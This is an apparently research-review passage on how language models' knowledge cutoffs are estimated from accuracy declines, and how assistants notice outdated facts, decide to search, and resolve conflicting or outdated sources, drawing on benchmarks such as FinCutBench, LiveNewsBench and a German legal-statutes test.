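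The older models score close to 25% throughout, so they are a limited control. They can be used to check whether guessing has become harder, but not whether recent facts are harder to remember. The reference model in TiC-LM, which was trained on every period, is better suited to that second check, but nobody outside the company that made a closed model can build one for it.

### Dates for individual models

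The declared dates in the table come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages, except GPT-5.6 Sol's, which the FinCutBench team took from OpenAI's documentation. The team found no declared cutoff for the Qwen models.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Boundary | Middle 90% of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
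| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (training data) | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | None found | April 2025 | February to July 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | None found | December 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None found | No decline found | – |

GPT-6 Astra's estimated knowledge boundary is stable, with all 1,000 repeats within a month of June 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February. That puts its boundary in February, which exactly matches its reliable knowledge cutoff. But only 46% of the repeats gave February, and about 10% found no boundary, so the match is partly luck.

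The two larger Qwen models came out in the same month, and the smaller of them has the later boundary by eight months. Both declined slowly and unevenly, which makes the end of the decline hard to place, and their ranges overlap, so the gap doesn't show that the smaller model's knowledge is more recent.

Qwen3.5-4B showed no decline in accuracy between January 2023 and its release in March 2026, and a decline appeared in only 7.2% of the repeats. Its knowledge must end before its release, so the most likely explanation is that it knew so few of these facts that its accuracy could hardly fall. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had the same problem in LLMLagBench, where it refused to answer 87% of the questions and averaged 0.04 out of 2.

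Model size affects the date in less extreme cases too. Pęzik and colleagues place the last change for Gemma 3 27B in May 2024 and the only change for Gemma 3 4B in January 2024, though Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for both. A small model retains fewer facts from its training data, and recent facts with little coverage are probably among the first it lacks.

### Why a boundary can be later than the declared date

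GPT-6 Astra's boundary is in June, two months after its declared cutoff in April. FinCutBench defines the boundary as the first month when accuracy is at the low level, so accuracy was still above that level in May. OpenAI's crawler collected pages until May, and some datasets ended later. A small amount of text from after April could easily have raised the score for May.

The declared date may also be earlier than the end of the training data. Anthropic explicitly defines its reliable knowledge cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is extensive, and that can be months before the last training text. OpenAI's page doesn't define its date. If it has a similar meaning, the declared cutoff of 30 April and the boundary in June are both correct.

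GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of four months is harder to interpret because the end of the decline is less certain than it looks from the date. The months used to date it end with its release in July 2026, and the low level has to last at least two months, so the program could not have found a boundary later than June.

Online services can also change their models without renaming them. The FinCutBench team tested Astra between 22 and 25 October 2026, about seven weeks after the model's release, and notes that the results apply to the version available then.

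### One cutoff or several

If a model's knowledge ended on a single day, its accuracy would drop within about a month. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes close, with a fitted decline from January to February 2025. The decline is much longer for GPT-5.6 Sol, from November 2025 to June 2026, and for Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2025 to June 2026.

One reason accuracy declines gradually is that the training text covers recent events thinly, as Dai and colleagues described. This can explain a fall in accuracy before the training text ends, but not one that continues afterwards, when the model has no training text from the period.

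Sol's scores begin to fall before its declared cutoff of February 2026 and continue to fall after it. Thin coverage of the months before the cutoff could explain the early part of the decline, but if scores stayed above the low level after February, the training data must have included some later text. Astra's summary shows that OpenAI combines datasets with different end dates. Sol has no such summary, so outsiders can't check whether its datasets also have different end dates.

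A model's knowledge can also seem to decline gradually when it ends at different dates for different subjects. Suppose a model knows nothing about industries after March, market prices after April, and the economy after June. Its score on each subject would fall suddenly, but the average would fall in three steps, and a line fitted to that average would show a gradual decline.

The boundary does differ by subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it is March 2026 for market-wide prices, June for industries, and August for the economy and policy. August is the latest month the program could have found. For individual stocks and funds, the program found no decline. With only 50 questions per subject each month, a difference of a month or two may be noise, but a difference of five months is less likely to be.

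Two tests of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has a declared cutoff of December 2023, give dates that are even further apart. In LLMLagBench, its last drop on news questions is in September 2023. On the financial facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), its accuracy falls to the level of guessing after the second quarter of 2021, more than two years earlier. The tests use different kinds of questions and rules for finding a boundary, which may explain part of the gap. The financial test doesn't put every model's cutoff too early, since its boundary for GPT-5, the third quarter of 2024, matches the declared date.

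A later boundary doesn't mean that a model knows more. GPT-5.6 Sol's boundary is March 2026 for English questions about the US market and June 2026 for Chinese questions about the Chinese market, but it got 64.4% of the US questions right and 54.4% of the Chinese ones. Because the test uses only one language for each market, it can't show whether language or coverage explains the difference.

A single cutoff is therefore a fair summary for a model like Grok-4, whose answers about the news got sharply worse around one date. For most of the others, it makes sense to name the subject and report when the decline began and ended. Someone who needs a model to have learned recent facts should use the start of the decline, while someone who needs it not to have learned them should use the end, plus a few months' margin.

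### Remembering company earnings

FinCutBench also checked whether its cutoff dates mattered in tasks outside its question set. In one task, models had to recall the earnings per share of large US companies for a particular quarter. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger.

GPT-5.6 Sol got 87.3% right for results published in the six months before its decline began, and 31.3% for results published after its boundary. An older model, Qwen2.5 72B, fell from 13.3% to 4.0% on the same questions, so the later figures were also harder to guess. Subtracting Qwen's fall from Sol's leaves 46.7 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 40.3% to 29.7%, which was not more than the older model's fall, within the margin of error.

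Sol probably knew fewer of the later results than the 31.3% it got right, because it did no better from memory than by forecasting. To test its forecasting, the researchers gave Sol each company's recent accounts and guidance, all from before the quarter began, and asked it to predict the same figures. By the same standard of accuracy, 60.2% of its forecasts were right for the earlier results and 32.3% for the later ones. On the earlier results, Sol's answers from memory beat its forecasts by 27 percentage points.

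## Whether assistants notice and correct outdated knowledge

Closed-book tests leave out web search, which many assistants can use. Suppose a user asks in late 2026 who the Governor of the Bank of England is, and the assistant was trained on text that ends in 2019. The assistant has to recognize that someone else may now hold the post, which requires a rough idea of today's date. It then has to search, find a page that names Bailey, and use that name instead of the one it learned in training. Researchers have tested all of these steps, mostly one at a time.

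### Recognizing that an answer may have changed

Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted the 4,031 questions in their RecencyQA dataset into 12 classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". Llama 3.3 70B labelled each question 13 times, and they took its most frequent label as the right one.

They then had six other models choose a class from the question alone. Gemma 3 27B did best. Given a few examples, it chose the same class as the dataset's label for 52% of the questions and was at most one class off for 79%. The 52% is less poor than it looks, because a model also chose the labels. When graduate students labelled 240 of the questions, their majority choice matched the dataset's label for only 76%.

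An assistant doesn't need the exact class. If its training text ended a year ago, mistaking "within a day" for "within a few days" does no harm. Mistaking "after many years" for "never" could do harm, even though both errors count as only one class off.

How quickly the answer to a question changes can depend on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change every few hours during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B such questions in two contexts that called for different classes. It was right 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but right in both for only 15% of the questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would have been 21%, so the model probably often gave the same class in both contexts.

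### Working out how much time has passed

To judge whether an answer is out of date, a model needs to know both how long such answers usually last and how much time has passed since its training text ended. If a post changes hands at random, once every five years on average, the chance of a new holder is about 10% after six months and 33% after two years. A model that assumes no time has passed would estimate the chance as zero.

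van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's notion of the present in two ways. They asked for the current year directly, and they also inferred it from verb tenses. After the words "In 2015 there", a model can continue with "was" or "were", or with "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past forms become less probable than the others is the model's implied current year.

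In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the implied current year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. When asked directly what year it was, OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B gave inconsistent answers after pretraining. After further training on example conversations, both answered 2023, the year their pretraining data ended. Without other information, these models therefore treat a date near the end of their training text as the present.

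Developers can put today's date in the system prompt. The Stanford team tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B trained with such prompts gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses implied that year only 1.7% of the time. The figures were 100% and 53.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, 100% and 1.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, and 29.6% and 25.6% for Gemma 3 27B.

The results show that a model can repeat the date in its prompt without applying it elsewhere, so asking an assistant for today's date is a poor test of whether it will take the date into account. However, most of the years tested are far from any date a real assistant would get, and a wrong verb tense does not mean that the assistant would fail to search.

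Assistants that do search can also get the current date wrong. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) includes questions that require finding a person or thing connected with a past event, then checking its current status. After retrieving a date such as October 2025, the assistants often treated it as the present, although it was January 2026. Explicitly telling them to prioritize the current date improved accuracy. The best models in the test, Doubao-Seed and GLM-4.7, averaged only 46% across all its questions.

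### Claimed and actual knowledge

An assistant could also decide to search because it recognizes that it lacks the answer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, which also measured where models' financial knowledge ends, tested whether models can tell when they lack an answer. Each question asked for a fact about the US at a particular date, such as inflation in June 2023, and offered three or four possible answers. In a second version, every answer appeared twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess by someone who doesn't know. The table gives percentages, and choosing at random would get about 27% right.

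| Model | Right answers | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 48 | 58 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 | 69 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 71 | 38 | 31 |

The accuracy column leaves out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, while the claims column covers all 2,226 facts. Of the facts in the accuracy column, GPT-5 claimed to know roughly 45%, still far below the 76% it got right.

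Some of GPT-5's denials of knowledge may be justified. It denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then picked the correct answer, 55.51, from four options, but recognizing a number is easier than recalling it. GPT-6 Astra likewise declined almost every question in FinCutBench when it was allowed to.

For an assistant with search, this kind of caution leads only to some unnecessary searches. Claiming to know facts from after the end of the model's knowledge is more dangerous. GPT-5 almost never did this, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 did it for only 3–4% of such facts. Llama 3.3 70B did it for 22%, and it kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

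A date in the prompt can also change how often a model claims to already know an answer without changing what it knows. When asked to answer as if on a date before the event, GPT-5 claimed to already know 1% of the answers, down from 39%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

### Deciding to search

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked assistants that could search 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believed to be later than the models' training text. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions.

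Mistral Small used search on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it got 38 of those right. It declined to answer 90 of the other 152, so it often seemed to detect that it lacked the answer but still didn't search. Mistral was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, but Grok received the same instructions and searched anyway. A programming error kept the instructions from reaching GPT-5 mini.

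The wording of the questions also mattered. A time cue (a year or a word such as "recent") appeared in 58% of the news questions and in only one of the other questions. The researchers scored each assistant on the news questions by roughly the share it searched for and got right, minus the share it did not search for. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on news questions with a time cue and 0.57–0.58 on those without.

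The question "Who is the Governor of the Bank of England?" contains no such cue. It may also be less likely to trigger a search because the model already has an old answer, whereas most of the November questions were about details it had never encountered.

Assistants also differ in how readily they search the web when answering ordinary requests. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. Another language model rated the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5. When a prompt led a model to search, the researchers also collected that model's answer with search turned off.

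| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Each row covers only the prompts for which that model searched, so the ratings are not comparable between models. Searching helped three of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched most often and did slightly worse with search. That difference is small, given that the rating came within one point of human ratings only about 70% of the time.

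Instructions explain part of the difference in search rates. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat's system prompt, it searched on 478 prompts, down from 634. GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140, so most of the gap between the two seems to come from the models themselves.

### Finding the answer

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested how well models find answers to 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. Most of the questions require several articles to answer. Each model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

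| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no thinking | 12.0 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best without search but came fourth and sixth with it. Some of their answers without search were good guesses. For example, GPT-5.2 correctly inferred that the CIA had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock, probably from the agency's history of covert operations.

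Some models did badly with search for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its requests to the search tool in the wrong format on 44% of the questions. Scores also depended on the search software. GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the researchers' program and 90% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% with the researchers' program to 40% with Anthropic's service. Zhang and colleagues could only speculate about the causes.

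LiveNewsBench deliberately leaves out questions whose answers may change, so it tests whether a model can find a new fact, but not whether the model would replace an outdated one.

### Choosing between conflicting pages

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions with fast-changing answers. Search raised accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4, from 34.0% to 64.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 16.7% to 40.3% for the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

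These gains depend on the search tool. When the team replaced OpenAI's search with Tavily, a third-party service, GPT-5.4 scored 41.0%, worse than with no search. Retrieved articles had also lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on Daily Oracle.

To find out why the two best models failed, a program first checked whether the search results for each wrong answer contained the necessary information. It then gave the model only the right pages and recorded a misreading if the model still answered wrongly. If the model answered correctly, the program added the other retrieved pages and counted a wrong answer as distraction.

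For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding the right page was usually easier than using it correctly. The researchers found misreading or distraction in 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed, and bad queries or missing pages in 27.8%. The figures for Gemini were 100% and 23.1%. A failure can count in both categories. GPT-5.4 got only 43 questions wrong and Gemini 51, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the categories is large.

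Outdated pages alone lowered accuracy only modestly. In a controlled version of the test, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly when given only the right pages, and 64.6% when Hu and colleagues added outdated ones. Its accuracy fell to 55.6% when some of the added pages were about a slightly different question, such as one with a figure for the United States when the question was about the whole world. These pages were often newer than the right one, so choosing the page with the latest date would not help. Adding false or misleadingly redated pages as well lowered accuracy to 43.1%.

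Asking GPT-5.4-mini to judge each page before answering raised that last score to 57.6%. The same step lowered its score from 64.6% to 62.5% when the only distractions were outdated pages.

All of this concerns conflicts between pages. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to testing a conflict with what a model learned in training. It tested two Qwen models with notes of the kind an assistant stores between conversations. When the notes included both an outdated fact and its correction, the models sometimes chose the outdated one. The outdated values often matched common knowledge, while the corrections were invented, so the models' training may have contributed to these errors.

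### When the older version is right

A new law usually doesn't apply to events before it took effect, so the correct answer to a legal question sometimes depends on the old law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions based on changes to German statutes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, and legal experts rejected more than half of its drafts.

In one question, a tenant objects by email to an eviction notice in February 2025. The objection is valid because emails have been legally acceptable for this purpose since January 2025. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order is unlawful because the rule that now allows it did not take effect until August 2017.

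The researchers tested each model closed-book, with web search, and with a program that reads the date in the question and supplies only the versions of the law in force on that date. The table shows the percentage of answers that applied exactly the right version for questions that involve a single provision.

| Model | Right version | Closed-book | Web search | Texts selected by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
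| ChatGPT-5.1 | New, from after the cutoff | 13.9 | 16.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New, from after the cutoff | 5.2 | 55.7 | 70.4 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 34.5 | 45.1 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 15.0 | 62.8 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old | 12.4 | 15.0 | 47.8 |

Web search barely helped ChatGPT-5.1 with new laws. Searching was optional, so the model may have answered many questions from memory. The closed-book scores are somewhat low because models were instructed to decline when they lacked information, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of its 113 questions.

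When the old version of the law was the right one, web search scored about 0.2 higher on the legal conclusion, on a scale from 0 to 1, for cases dated after October 2014 than for earlier ones. No other method showed a significant difference. Prior and colleagues suggest that web search favours current versions of the law.

Selecting texts by date was the most reliable method for every model, but it requires a question that states when the events happened and a collection of every version of the law. Few subjects have such a collection. Telling a model to always use the newest source would correct its answer in the tenant's case but lead to a wrong answer about the blood test.

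### What a closed-book forward score predicts

Closed-book forward performance matters most for questions on which the assistant does not search. If an assistant searches for a share s of the questions, then

accuracy = s × A + (1 − s) × C

where A is its accuracy when it searches and C its accuracy when it doesn't. For Mistral Small on the November news questions, s was 0.20, A was 0.97 and C about 0.28, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.42. With no search tool at all, it scored 0.39. An excellent search tool added only 3 percentage points because the model seldom used it. For GPT-5 mini, which searched for about 90% of these questions, C hardly affects the result.

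A model's score without search is a much less dependable guide to its score with search in LiveNewsBench than in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The correlation between the two scores is only about 0.25 across the nine rows of the LiveNewsBench table, compared with about 0.92 across the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested.

The difference probably comes from the choice of models and questions. Hu and colleagues included both small open models and leading commercial ones, and stronger models tend to do better at everything. Many of their questions concerned 2025 or earlier, so GPT-5.4, with a stated cutoff of August 2025, could have learned some of the answers in training. In LiveNewsBench, few models knew the answers, and their scores with search depended heavily on how well they used it.

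Even the high correlation doesn't show that newer training text would improve an assistant that searches. Showing that would require comparing two versions of the same model that use the same search tool and differ only in how recent their training text is. Newer text could still help the assistant, for example by giving it the right names to search for or by keeping it from giving an old answer without searching.

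To find out where an assistant fails, a tester could ask it who the Governor of the Bank of England is with search available, with search required, and with the right page supplied. If the assistant names Bailey only when search is required, it is failing to search when it should. If it names him only when given the page, it either can't find the page or can't pick it out from the others. If it still answers "Carney" when given the page, better search will not help.
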